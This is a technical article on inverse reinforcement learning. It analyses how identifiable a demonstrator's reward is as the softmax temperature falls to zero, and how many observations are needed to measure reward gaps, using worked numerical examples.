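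This agrees with the general theory. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in finite problems the limit exists and is the optimal policy with the most discounted entropy. Müller and Cayci describe the limit the same way, but one of their theorems also equates it with the uniform policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes the low-temperature policy as approximately uniform over the best actions. This is correct if the tied actions lead to the same amount of future choice, but C and D show that it is not correct in general.

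Jhaveri and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. As the temperature falls, their numerical estimate of the maximum-causal-entropy policy puts all its probability on one of two tied actions. The exact limiting policy cannot do this, because exp(γE[h(s′)]) is positive for every optimal action. But h can be as large as 10 log 2 in one next state and zero in another, which makes one tied action 2⁹ = 512 times as likely as the other. The less likely action would then have a probability of about 0.002, which is easy to mistake for zero in a plot.

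The two demonstrators end up with different policies, even though their values converge, because the policy formula divides values by λ. A difference of λh in value becomes a difference of h in the exponent, however small λ is. Jhaveri and colleagues remove this difference by calculating the soft values at a second temperature that goes to zero faster than the one used for choosing actions, and they prove that the limiting policy is then uniform over the optimal actions. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is the extreme case, where the values are calculated at temperature zero from the start.

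In both limits, the policy gives every optimal action a positive probability and every inferior action zero probability. It depends only on which actions are optimal, on the transitions and on γ, so it carries no information about how much worse the inferior actions are. The split of 0.35 to 0.65, for example, reflects the number of optimal actions in C and D, and it would be the same whether the inferior actions there were worse by 0.01 or by 1,000. Both limits therefore satisfy the two assumptions that Skalse and colleagues made about an optimal demonstrator.

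### Convergence is not uniform near ties

For any fixed reward, a low enough temperature makes every inferior action as rare as we like, but how low depends on the reward. In a state with two actions, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the worse one less than 1% of the time only if the temperature λ is below about g/4.6. In the two-state example, λ must be below 0.41 in state A and 0.087 in state B. The required temperature falls to zero as the gap g does, so no single temperature is low enough for all rewards.

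Let the gap shrink together with the temperature, so that g = cλ for some constant c. The worse action then has probability

1/(1 + exp(cλ/λ)) = 1/(1 + e^c),

which does not depend on λ. With c = 1 the demonstrator takes the worse action 27% of the time at λ = 0.1, and just as often at λ = 10⁻⁶. A suitable choice of c gives any probability between 0 and 1/2. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator the formula is the same if both actions lead to equally much future choice. If they don't, it can go on preferring a slightly worse action at arbitrarily low temperatures. In the example with C and D, the action that leads to D remains the more likely one in the limit as long as its gap is below 0.62λ, because 0.9 log 2 ≈ 0.62.

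In the two-state example, with the other rewards unchanged, staying in B ties with returning to A when the reward for staying is 0.9. At λ = 0.001, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator stays in B with probability 0.00005 if that reward is 0.89, 0.27 if it is 0.899, 0.5 if it is 0.9 and 0.99995 if it is 0.901. The probability changes faster above 0.9 because a demonstrator who stays once will then keep staying, so each increase in the reward counts ten times. The change is smooth at every positive temperature, but the range of rewards over which it happens shrinks in proportion to λ. At zero temperature, the whole change happens at 0.9, which illustrates Cao and colleagues' remark that an optimal agent's choice does not vary smoothly with the reward.

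Jhaveri and colleagues show that if no action value changes by more than ε, and ε is below λ/2, then no action's probability changes by more than about 0.61ε/λ. The factor 0.61/λ grows without limit as λ falls, and the policy can come close to the bound near a tie. For example, raising one of two tied values by ε and lowering the other by ε moves the probabilities by about 0.5ε/λ. Away from ties, the sensitivity vanishes as λ falls, so a cold demonstrator's behaviour hardly responds to the reward there. At λ = 0.1, widening a gap from 0 to 0.1 cuts the probability of the worse action from 0.5 to 0.27, but widening the gap in A from 1.9 to 2.0 only cuts it from 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁹.

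## Why the identified set jumps at zero temperature

Suppose the reward in the two-state example stays at 1, 0, 0, 0.5 while the temperature falls. At every positive λ, an observer with unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator recovers the gaps 1.9 and 0.4 exactly, and so identifies the same plane of rewards.

| λ | Probability of leaving A | Probability of staying in B | Rewards that fit |
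|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.401 | g_A = 1.9 and g_B = 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.018 | g_A = 1.9 and g_B = 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸³ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | g_A = 1.9 and g_B = 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | any g_A > 0 and g_B > 0 |

At every positive λ, the identified class is the shaping class of the true reward, so its limit as λ goes to zero is also that class. At λ = 0, the identified class is the much larger optimal-action class. The jump adds one dimension for each inferior action, so there is no jump if all actions tie in every state.

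The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator has the same discontinuity. The undetectable changes to a reward are the same at every temperature λ > 0, and this part of the result also holds for continuous states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that these changes depend on the demonstrator's behaviour only through which events have probability zero, and that those events are the same for all maximum-causal-entropy behaviour. Lowering the temperature makes errors rarer, but they become impossible only at λ = 0.

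### Why the gaps disappear only at zero

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, λ log π(a|s) differs from −g(s,a) by at most λ log k, so it converges to −g(s,a) as λ goes to zero. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the difference is λ(γE[h_λ(s′)] − h_λ(s)), which also vanishes because h_λ is bounded. The policy converges to one that never takes an inferior action. If each state has a single best action, the limiting policy takes that action with probability 1, so all rewards with the same best actions have the same limiting policy.

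Rewards of 0.5 and −5 for staying in B give gaps of 0.4 and 5.9. At λ = 0.1, the demonstrator stays in B with probability 0.018 under the first reward and 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ under the second. At λ = 0.01, the probabilities are 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 5.8 × 10⁻²⁵⁷. The difference between the policies vanishes as λ shrinks, but λ log π stays close to −0.4 under the first reward and −5.9 under the second, because the magnitude of log π grows roughly as 1/λ. At λ = 0, the product would be zero times minus infinity, which is undefined.

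For this reason, we cannot set λ = 0 in the formula R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] that Cao and colleagues proved. The logarithmic term would disappear, leaving only rewards under which every action ties. That set of rewards is correct for an optimal demonstrator who takes every action, but not for one who always takes A.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that covers both cases. Without safety constraints, the rewards that fit a policy are the sum of three parts:

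- the gradient of the entropy term, which is λ log π up to shaping
- any shaping
- any reduction in the reward of an action that the policy never takes.

At positive λ, the gradient does not exist for a policy that gives some action zero probability, so no reward fits such a policy. At λ = 0, the gradient is zero for every policy, and the third part allows the gaps of untaken actions to have any size. For the policy that always stays in A and returns from B, the set of fitting rewards is therefore empty at every positive temperature and four-dimensional at zero.

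The identified set jumps only at policies that leave some action out. If a fixed policy takes every action, the gaps an observer infers from it shrink steadily to zero as λ falls, and zero is also their value for an optimal demonstrator who takes every action. For example, with the probabilities fixed at 0.130 and 0.401, the implied gaps are 1.9 and 0.4 at λ = 1, and 0.19 and 0.04 at λ = 0.1.

Because of the entropy bonus, the observer can recover the gaps between rewards at every positive λ and loses them only at λ = 0. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares this bonus with a penalty of half the sum of squared probabilities, in a problem with one state and two actions worth 0 and 2. Under the entropy bonus with λ = 1, the agent takes the worse action with probability 0.12. Under the squared penalty it never takes the worse action, so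 that action's reward could be any lower number without changing the agent's behavior. If we multiply the squared penalty by λ, the agent stops taking the worse action once λ falls to the size of the gap, so the observer loses the gap at a positive temperature. The entropy bonus prevents this because its gradient grows without limit as a probability approaches zero.

### How the small classes make up the large set

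So far the reward has stayed fixed as the temperature falls. If the reward can change too, a sequence of noisy policies can approach the same optimal policy in many ways. A two-part derivation shows that the limits of the corresponding rewards make up exactly the feasible set.

For the first part, suppose that temperatures λₙ go to zero, policies πₙ converge to π₀, rewards Rₙ converge to R, and a noisy demonstrator at temperature λₙ with reward Rₙ follows πₙ. Then π₀ is optimal for R. To see why, consider an action whose gap g(s,a) under R is positive. Gaps vary continuously with the reward, so the gap under Rₙ eventually exceeds g(s,a)/2. From then on, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the action with probability at most exp(−g(s,a)/(2λₙ)), which goes to zero. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the bound is at most k^(γ/(1−γ)) times as large, so it also goes to zero. Therefore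 π₀ never takes an action that is inferior under R.

For the second part, take any reward R in the feasible set of π₀, with optimal values v and gaps g. We need noisy policies that converge to π₀ and fitting rewards that converge to R. In each state, give every action a weight:

- π₀(a|s), if π₀ takes the action
- exp(−(g(s,a) + √λ)/λ), if π₀ never takes it.

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in its state gives a policy π_λ. As λ goes to zero, the second kind of weight vanishes even when the gap is zero, because √λ/λ = 1/√λ grows without limit. So π_λ converges to π₀.

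At the same time λ log π_λ(a|s) converges to −g(s,a) for every action. If π₀ takes the action, its probability stays away from zero, so λ log π_λ(a|s) goes to zero, and the gap is zero because π₀ is optimal for R. If π₀ never takes it, λ log π_λ(a|s) is −g(s,a) − √λ plus a term that vanishes. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator follows π_λ if its reward is

λ log π_λ(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

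and this converges to v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − g(s,a), which is R. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator we subtract λ log max_b π_λ(b|s) from the reward, and this term also goes to zero.

The √λ matters only for ties. Suppose R is the constant reward 1, 1, 1, 1 and π₀ always stays in A and returns from B. Under the construction, the demonstrator leaves A with probability about exp(−1/√λ), which is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ at λ = 0.01 and 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at λ = 0.0001. The gaps that fit these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. As λ goes to zero, the demonstrator becomes less likely to leave A, even though the reward approaches one under which leaving loses no reward. The construction also covers uneven splits. If π₀ takes two tied actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the fitting gap for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is 0.85λ, which also goes to zero.

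In the constant-reward example, the rewards have to change with λ, because a demonstrator whose reward was constant at every temperature would always leave A half the time. Fixed rewards lead to π₀ only if both gaps are positive, so they make up the optimal-action class. Rewards that change with λ add the boundary of that class, which completes the feasible set. Someone who sees only π₀ cannot tell whether the rewards were fixed or changed with λ.

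The set of fitting rewards, as a function of the policy and the temperature, is outer semicontinuous but not inner semicontinuous at π₀ and λ = 0. Outer semicontinuity means that if rewards from nearby sets converge, their limit belongs to the set at the limit point. The first part of the derivation proves this. Inner semicontinuity would require every reward in the set at the limit point to be close to some reward in each nearby set, however the policy and temperature approach π₀ and 0. The second part proves only that each reward is the limit of rewards from nearby sets along some approach.

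The policies of the original reward are an approach that fails. The reward 1, 0, 0, −5 is in the feasible set, but the set at every positive λ is the plane with gaps 1.9 and 0.4. As long as staying in A and returning from B are best,

g_B = 0.9 R(A, stay) + 0.1 R(B, return) − R(B, stay).

Changing each reward by at most ε therefore changes g_B by at most 2ε. Reducing the gap from 5.9 to 0.4 requires changing at least one reward by 2.75 or more, whatever the temperature.

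### Why an optimal demonstrator cannot vary continuously

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how an optimal demonstrator behaves. This alone means that its policy cannot vary continuously with the reward. Skalse and Abate prove in Proposition 61 that a behavioural model that is continuous and unaffected by the scale of the reward must assign the same policy to every reward. The proof multiplies any reward R by a positive number c and lets c go to zero. The policy for cR is always the policy for R, but cR approaches the zero reward, so by continuity the policy for R must equal the policy for the zero reward.

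Skalse and Abate state this for models whose policies give every action a positive probability. Their proof does not use that condition, so it also applies to an optimal demonstrator with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Such a demonstrator acts differently under different rewards, so its policy must be discontinuous.

The argument proves a discontinuity only at the zero reward, which lies on the boundary of every other optimal-action class. Skalse and Abate accept that a continuous model could depend on scale near the zero reward but not elsewhere, though they find this somewhat unnatural. An optimal demonstrator who splits ties evenly is also discontinuous away from the zero reward. In the two-state example it has only nine possible policies, so its policy must jump somewhere along any path between two rewards with different best actions.

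The noisy demonstrators avoid the problem because their policies depend on the reward's scale. As the scale c shrinks, their policies move smoothly towards uniform choice. The range of rewards over which this happens narrows as the temperature λ falls, as it does near any other tie.

Their Proposition 60 concerns models that reveal exactly how a reward ranks all policies, and nothing more. A continuous model of this kind cannot produce every policy that takes all actions, roughly because the rewards have one dimension too few once we ignore shaping and scale. Proposition 61 implies the stronger result that no continuous model of this kind exists. Multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves the ranking, so such a model would have to be constant, and a constant model reveals no ranking. A continuous model must therefore either change its policy when some reward is rescaled or give the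 same policy for two rewards that rank policies differently.

### When the temperature is unknown

An observer who does not know λ cannot detect a change that scales the reward and the temperature together. At every positive temperature, this observer knows the reward up to shaping and positive scaling.

In the two-state example this still fixes the ratio of the gaps, 1.9/0.4 = 4.75. At λ = 0.1 the log-odds of the two errors are −19 and −4, which have the same ratio. The rewards that fit form a three-dimensional region, with v(A), v(B) and the common scale free to vary. At λ = 0 the observer can't recover the ratio either, and the region becomes four-dimensional, so the jump adds one dimension instead of two.

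If the temperature is unknown, the jump disappears only if the whole problem has at most one inferior action. The person choosing between tea and coffee has only one, coffee, so an observer who doesn't know λ learns only that she prefers tea, however often she takes coffee by mistake.

*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) separates reward from temperature to study migrating white storks, which may differ in what they prefer and how consistently they act on it. It represents each class by the reward that averages zero over the actions in each state, which rules out shaping, and has an overall size of 1, which rules out scaling. With equal weights on all actions and states, the reward 1, 0, 0, 0.5 becomes 1.38, −1.38, −0.31, 0.31, and a temperature of 1 becomes 2.25.

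Zhu and colleagues prove that if the observer knows the environment and every state is reachable from every other, the distribution of sufficiently long trajectories determines both the standard reward and the temperature. For one demonstrator and n states, trajectories of 2n − 1 actions are long enough, so three actions are enough in the two-state example. The observer still needs unlimited trajectories of this length to know their distribution exactly.

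Fixing the size of the reward also makes "low temperature" precise. An observer who assumes λ = 1 while the demonstrator cools will infer gaps of 19 and 4 when the true temperature is 0.1, and 190 and 40 when it is 0.01. As the temperature goes to zero, the planes of fitting rewards move off to infinity, so they have no limit, although the ratio of the gaps stays at 4.75.

### The order of limits

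The exact theory first fixes a positive temperature and lets the amount of data go to infinity. The observer then knows the policy and recovers the shaping class. Lowering the temperature afterwards doesn't change that class.

If we instead take the temperature λ to zero before letting the number of steps N go to infinity, the observer learns which actions are best in the states the demonstrator visits, but not the gaps. Let Δ be the smallest positive gap. At any step, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes an error with probability at most (k − 1)exp(−Δ/λ), so the probability of any error in N steps is at most N(k − 1)exp(−Δ/λ). For fixed N, this goes to zero with λ. In the two-state example at λ = 0.01, the probability of any error in a million steps is below 5 × 10⁻¹². A record without errors could equally have come from an optimal demonstrator.

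We can also let the number of observations grow as the temperature λ falls. Suppose the observer sees exp(c/λ) visits to each state, for some constant c > 0. The expected number of times that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes an action with gap g is about exp((c − g)/λ). As λ falls, this number grows without bound if g is below c and vanishes if g is above c. In the limit, the observer therefore recovers every gap below c exactly, and learns only that the other gaps are at least c.

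With c = 1 in the two-state example, the observer finds that g_B is 0.4 and that g_A is at least 1, so three of the four coordinates remain free. If c exceeds 1.9, the observer recovers both gaps and obtains the plane. As c goes to zero, the lower bounds disappear and only the optimal-action class remains. The two orders of limits therefore give the two ends of a continuous range of outcomes.

### Whether the jump depends on exact knowledge

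The definition of identifiability used by Skalse and colleagues assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, since it counts two rewards as distinguishable if their policies differ at all. Nobody can measure a probability of 10⁻⁸³, so the jump might seem to be an artefact of this assumption.

We can test the objection by assuming that the observer knows each probability only to within 0.001. The table shows which gaps the observer cannot rule out if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and its true gaps are 1.9 and 0.4.

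| λ | Gap in A | Gap in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 to 1.91 | 0.396 to 0.404 |
| 0.1 | at least 0.69 | 0.394 to 0.406 |
| 0.05 | at least 0.35 | at least 0.33 |
| 0.01 | at least 0.07 | at least 0.07 |
| 0 | at least 0 | at least 0 |

There is no longer a jump at zero, because the lower limits fall steadily and the set of possible rewards grows into the feasible set. So the objection is right that the discontinuity at λ = 0 requires exact knowledge.

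But dropping that assumption leaves the observer worse off, because the gaps become unbounded at a positive temperature. Once an error's probability is below the measurement tolerance, the observer cannot rule out that it is zero, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. This happens at about λ = 0.28 for the gap in A and λ = 0.058 for the gap in B. Greater precision lowers these temperatures slowly, because they depend on the logarithm of the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.000001 only halves them, to 0.14 and 0.029.

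Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also drop the assumption that the observed policy exactly matches the model. They characterise when a behavioural model is robust to small perturbations of the policy, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

Cao and colleagues recognise that estimation errors are inevitable and that the linear equations combining the policies of two agents with different discount factors or environments must be well-conditioned to give a reliable answer. At low temperature, errors become a problem earlier, when the observer takes the logarithm of a small probability. With two actions, a small error δ in the probability p of the worse action changes the inferred gap by about λδ/(p(1 − p)). At λ = 0.1, the factor multiplying δ is about 6 for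 the gap in B and 18 million for the gap in A, so the same policy can determine the gap in B accurately and leave the gap in A almost undetermined.

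## How many observations a near-deterministic demonstrator requires

The problem is less severe than the factor of 18 million for the gap in A suggests, because estimating a small probability by counting gives a small absolute error. After N visits to a state with two actions, the estimate of p, the probability of the worse action, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which shrinks as p does and cancels part of the factor.

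For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the gap is again the temperature times the log-odds:

g = λ log((1 − p)/p).

Multiplying the factor λ/(p(1 − p)) by the standard error of p gives the standard error of the gap, λ/√(N p(1 − p)). If we want that to equal some target δ, we need N = λ²/(δ² p(1 − p)) visits. Since p = 1/(1 + exp(g/λ)), the quantity 1/(p(1 − p)) is (1 + exp(g/λ))(1 + exp(−g/λ)), and

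N = (λ/δ)² (2 + 2 cosh(g/λ)),

where cosh x is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). The visits can all come from one long trajectory, because the policy depends only on the current state and each visit is a fresh draw from it. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the difference between the two soft values takes the place of g.

The table applies the formula to a gap of 1 and a target of δ = 0.1.

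| λ | Probability of the worse action | Visits for a standard error of 0.1 | Errors expected in those visits | Visits for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 509 | 137 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 238 | 28 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 602 | 4 | 447 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 | 1 | 66,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 0.25 | 1.5 × 10⁹ |

The last two rows of the third column are too low. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and at low temperature the number of visits it gives would produce only about (λ/δ)² errors on average. At λ = 0.05 that average is 0.25, so 78% of observers would see no error in 1.2 × 10⁸ visits and have no finite estimate. At these temperatures the last column, roughly 3 exp(g/λ), is the better guide.

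Nearly all the observations needed to estimate the gap for a low-temperature demonstrator are those made while waiting for the first error. With m observed errors, the standard error of the gap is about λ/√m, so at λ = 0.05 one or two errors locate the gap to within about 0.05.

### The most informative temperature

As the temperature λ falls, the number of visits in the table first decreases and then increases. At high temperature the demonstrator chooses almost at random, so p is close to 1/2 whatever the gap is, and N grows as 4(λ/δ)². At λ = 10, the observer would need 40,100 visits.

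To find the minimum, write y = g/(2λ). Because 2 + 2 cosh(2y) = 4 cosh² y, the formula becomes

N = (g/δ)² (cosh y / y)².

This is smallest where y tanh y = 1, which gives y ≈ 1.20 and λ ≈ 0.42g. The demonstrator then takes the worse action about 8% of the time, and the observer needs 2.28(g/δ)² visits, or 228 for the gap in the table. So an observer who knows the tea drinker's temperature learns the strength of her preference fastest when she takes coffee about once in twelve cups.

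Too little noise increases the number of visits the observer needs far more than too much noise does. The observer needs about 4,500 visits at eight times the best temperature and about 59 million at one eighth of it, even by the optimistic formula.

No single temperature is best for estimating gaps of different sizes. In the two-state example, the best temperature is 0.79 for the gap of 1.9 in A and 0.17 for the gap of 0.4 in B. At λ = 0.79, estimating each gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 820 visits to A and 270 to B. At λ = 0.167, the same precision takes 36 visits to B and about 240,000 to A.

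### Several actions in one state

With more than two actions, we can compare how precisely the data determine each gap by using the Fisher information. This matrix measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as the parameters move away from their true values, and its inverse gives the variances of the estimates in large samples. For the gaps of inferior actions a and b in one state, each visit contributes

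π(a)(1 − π(a))/λ² if a = b, and −π(a)π(b)/λ² otherwise.

Inverting the matrix gives the variance of each estimated gap after N visits:

(λ²/N)(1/π(a) + 1/π(a*)),

where a* is the best action. At low temperature π(a*) is close to 1 and 1/π(a) is close to exp(g(a)/λ), so the variances of two gaps differ by a factor of about exp((g(a) − g(b))/λ).

Suppose a state has a best action and two others with gaps of 0.5 and 1. At λ = 1, estimating the larger gap takes 1.4 times as many visits as estimating the smaller one to the same precision. At λ = 0.1 it takes 147 times as many, and at λ = 0.05 about 22,000 times. The estimation problem becomes ill-conditioned as λ falls, because the data determine the gaps of near-best actions well and those of bad actions hardly at all.

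The choice of error measure can hide this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for rewards that are linear in their parameters, the squared error of the estimated parameters falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The error is measured in the Hessian norm, which weights each direction by the curvature of the loss. In a two-action choice, the curvature of the negative log-likelihood is p(1 − p)/λ² per visit. If the true gap is 1 and λ = 0.05, an estimate of 11 has a squared error of only 0.00008 in this norm. The guarantee therefore allows very large errors in the gaps of actions that the demonstrator almost never takes.

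### The range of gaps that N visits can measure

In N visits, a cold demonstrator takes an action with gap g about N exp(−g/λ) times. This number is 1 when

g = λ log N,

which is roughly the largest gap that N visits can measure. For larger gaps, the observer will probably see nothing and learns only a lower bound.

An action with probability p stays unseen for N visits with probability (1 − p)^N, which is below 5% if p is above 3/N. An observer who never sees the action in N visits can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that its gap is at least about λ log(N/3). With a million visits and λ = 0.1, this lower bound is 1.27, and the readable range ends at about 1.38.

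| True gap | Errors expected in a million visits at λ = 0.1 | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18,000 | the gap, with a standard error of 0.0008 |
| 0.9 | 123 | the gap, with a standard error of 0.009 |
| 1.2 | 6 | the gap, with a standard error of about 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | usually only that it exceeds 1.27 |
| 1.9 | 0.006 | almost always only that it exceeds 1.27 |

The edge of the range is sharp. Between gaps of 1.2 and 1.5, the observer goes from a good estimate to a probable blank.

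The range grows slowly with more data. Ten times as many visits add only 2.3λ to it, and doubling it requires squaring N. At λ = 0.1, a tenfold increase in visits adds 0.23, and the observer needs about 180 million visits to reach a gap of 1.9.

A cautious error bound can halve the range of measurable reward gaps. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* accounts for finite samples by widening the set of fitting rewards to cover errors in the estimated policy. The widening needed depends on how rare the actions are. If an estimated probability is within ε of the true value p, its logarithm can be off by up to ε/(p − ε), which becomes infinite when ε reaches p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same ε for common and rare actions, about 1.36/√N at 95% confidence after N visits. With a million visits ε is 0.0014, so at λ = 0.1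 the limit on the logarithm's error is finite only for gaps below about 0.66. A tolerance that shrinks with p, as the true sampling error does, avoids this loss.

As the readable range grows, the class of rewards consistent with the observations shrinks from the large one that an optimal demonstrator leaves to the small one that a noisy demonstrator leaves. The previous section considered exp(c/λ) visits to each state, which keeps λ log N fixed at c as the temperature falls. If N grows faster than that, for example as exp(1/λ²), the range expands without limit and the observer eventually measures every gap, so only the shaping class remains.

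If N grows more slowly, the range shrinks to nothing even as the data accumulate. Take N = 1/λ³:

- At λ = 0.1 the observer has 1,000 visits and can read gaps up to 0.69.
- At λ = 0.01 there are a million visits, and the range ends at 0.14.
- At λ = 0.001 there are a billion visits, and it ends at 0.02.

If the number of observations grows only as a power of 1/λ, the lower bound on each unseen action's gap falls to zero as the temperature λ goes to zero. In the limit, the observer cannot rule out any positive gap for an inferior action, and the remaining rewards fill the feasible set, including the boundary where actions tie.

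### Actions the demonstrator never takes

Suppose the demonstrator visits a two-action state N times and always takes the better action. The likelihood of this record is

(1/(1 + exp(−g/λ)))^N,

which increases with g and approaches 1 but never reaches it. Maximum likelihood therefore has no finite answer, since any proposed gap fits the data less well than a larger one. For a million visits at λ = 0.1, the likelihood is 0.05 at a gap of 1.27, 0.74 at 1.5 and 0.994 at 1.9. At a gap of 5 it differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Beyond the readable range the likelihood is almost flat, so the data give practically no reason to prefer 5 to 1.9.

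Statisticians call this problem separation when it occurs in logistic regression. If some combination of the predictors perfectly separates the two outcomes, the fitted coefficients grow without limit. Economists call it the zero-share problem when they estimate demand for many products at once. The usual method takes the logarithm of each product's market share, which is undefined for a product with no sales in the sample. Dropping such products biases the estimates, because the unpopular products that remain are those that happened to sell.

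The same bias affects an observer who discards unseen actions. The smallest positive frequency in N visits is 1/N, so no finite estimate of the gap can exceed λ log(N − 1). With a million visits at λ = 0.1, this limit is 1.38. An action with a gap of 1.9 rarely appears in a sample of this size. When it does, its estimated gap is at most 1.38, and otherwise the estimate is infinite.

Some practical corrections keep the estimated reward gap finite when an action is never observed, but they cannot recover the gap's true size. For example, adding half an observation to each count gives an estimated gap of 1.45 here, whether the true gap is 1.9 or 190. Any finite value for an unseen action depends on a prior, a penalty or a cap, and reward-learning algorithms differ in which they use.

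Assuming a simple form for the reward does not always help either. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features with unknown weights, and the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes no errors in the record. Doubling all the weights doubles every gap, which makes an error-free record more likely. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as we scale up the true weights, so the overall scale of the reward has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. A single observed error stops this particular divergence, because the likelihood of that error falls towards zero as its gap grows.

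### States the demonstrator rarely visits

So far N has been the number of visits to a single state. An observer who watches trajectories does not choose which states the demonstrator visits, and at low temperature the demonstrator may reach some states only after making an error.

In the two-state example at λ = 0.1, the formula gives about 57 visits to B for a standard error of 0.1 in B's gap. The demonstrator leaves A about once every 180 million steps, then averages 1.02 visits to B before returning. The 57 visits therefore take about 10¹⁰ steps, or more than 300 years at one step per second. This estimate is optimistic because the observer can expect to see only one error, where the demonstrator stays in B, in those 57 visits. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the observer needs about 165 visits, or 3 × 10¹⁰ steps.

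When the observer can see an action only after an earlier error, the probabilities multiply and the gaps add. The demonstrator stays in B on a fraction of about exp(−(1.9 + 0.4)/λ) of all steps, so a trajectory of N steps from A can measure B's gap only if

g_A + g_B < λ log N.

When the demonstrator starts from A, the gap of 0.4 in B is harder to measure than the larger gap of 1.9 in A. By the time the observer has seen 57 visits to B, they have also seen about 56 departures from A, enough to estimate A's gap with a standard error of 0.013.

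This difficulty comes from where the trajectories start. If the observer could place the demonstrator in B, the 57 visits would take about 56 short trajectories. If every trajectory starts in A and lasts 100 steps, the observer needs about 5.3 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing B at least once.

Results that assume unlimited data do not show how many observations are needed. According to Theorem 3.4 of Skalse and colleagues, a noisy demonstrator's trajectories leave out only what no sequence of actions can reach. B is reachable from A, so trajectories from A identify B's gap at every positive temperature. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) also define the set of rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior using every state the demonstrator reaches with positive probability, however small. They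 first treat the policy in those states as known, which corresponds to having infinite data, and then consider finite data.

Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues covers an optimal demonstrator, whose trajectories also omit states that it could reach but does not visit. At λ = 0.1, Theorem 3.4 applies to the demonstrator in the example, but a record of a million steps from A has only a 0.0056 probability of containing B, so it will usually look like the case in Theorem 3.6. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work the question of how the information in a data set depends on its size.

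The observer still learns something about B from knowing that the demonstrator is noisy. If the other three rewards are known, an optimal demonstrator who never leaves A shows that the reward for staying in B is below 1.11. For the noisy demonstrator, a million steps without a departure show with 95% confidence that the gap in A is at least 1.27. The value of B is then at most (10 − 1.27)/0.9 = 9.7. The reward for staying in B is therefore at most 0.97, because staying forever is worth ten times the reward per step. This limit is tighter but still above 0.9, the reward at which staying and returning tie, so the observer cannot tell which action is better in B.

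### Assuming a minimum probability

One way to obtain finite sample sizes is to assume that every action the demonstrator ever takes has at least some minimum probability. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) make this assumption in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they study how many samples an observer needs to estimate the feasible set. They assume that the demonstrator is optimal and that the observer can ask it for an action in any state, so coverage is not a problem. If the policy does not change over time and the observer knows that it is deterministic, one query per state is enough.

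A demonstrator that mixes between tied actions is harder to learn from. Every action it takes must be a best action, so the feasible set depends on which actions it takes but not on how often. To learn which actions these are from samples, Metelli and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes each action either never or with probability at least π_min, a known constant. After n questions in a state, the chance of missing any given action that the demonstrator takes is at most (1 − π_min)ⁿ. Keeping this bound below 5% requires about 3/π_min questions, or about 300 if π_min is 0.01.

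Metelli and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this requirement. Their proof compares a demonstrator who always takes one action with another who, in one state, takes a second action with probability π_min. Rewards range from −1 to 1. If the first demonstrator is the real one, the second action could have a reward of −1 while the first has a reward of 1. If the second demonstrator is the real one, the two actions must be equally good. An observer who cannot tell the demonstrators apart may therefore be wrong by at least 1 about some reward.

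With S states, a policy that does not change over time and a failure probability η, the lower bound on the expected number of samples is

S log(1/η) / (4 log(1/(1 − π_min))).

For small π_min this is about S log(1/η)/(4π_min), which grows without limit as π_min goes to zero. Metelli and colleagues conclude that the problem cannot be learned without the assumption. With seven states and η = 0.05, the bound is about 520 samples if π_min is 0.01 and 940 million if π_min is 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, the probability with which the two-state demonstrator leaves A at λ = 0.1. Their algorithm matches this dependence up to logarithmic factors. The number of samples needed to learn the policy does not depend on how accurately the observer wants to know the rewards, because only the list of actions matters.

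A noisy demonstrator takes every action, so for it the assumption has a different meaning. With two actions, p ≥ π_min is equivalent to

g ≤ λ log((1 − π_min)/π_min).

Assuming a minimum action probability π_min therefore means assuming that about 1/π_min visits are enough to measure every gap. For any fixed π_min, this assumption fails once the demonstrator's temperature is low enough.

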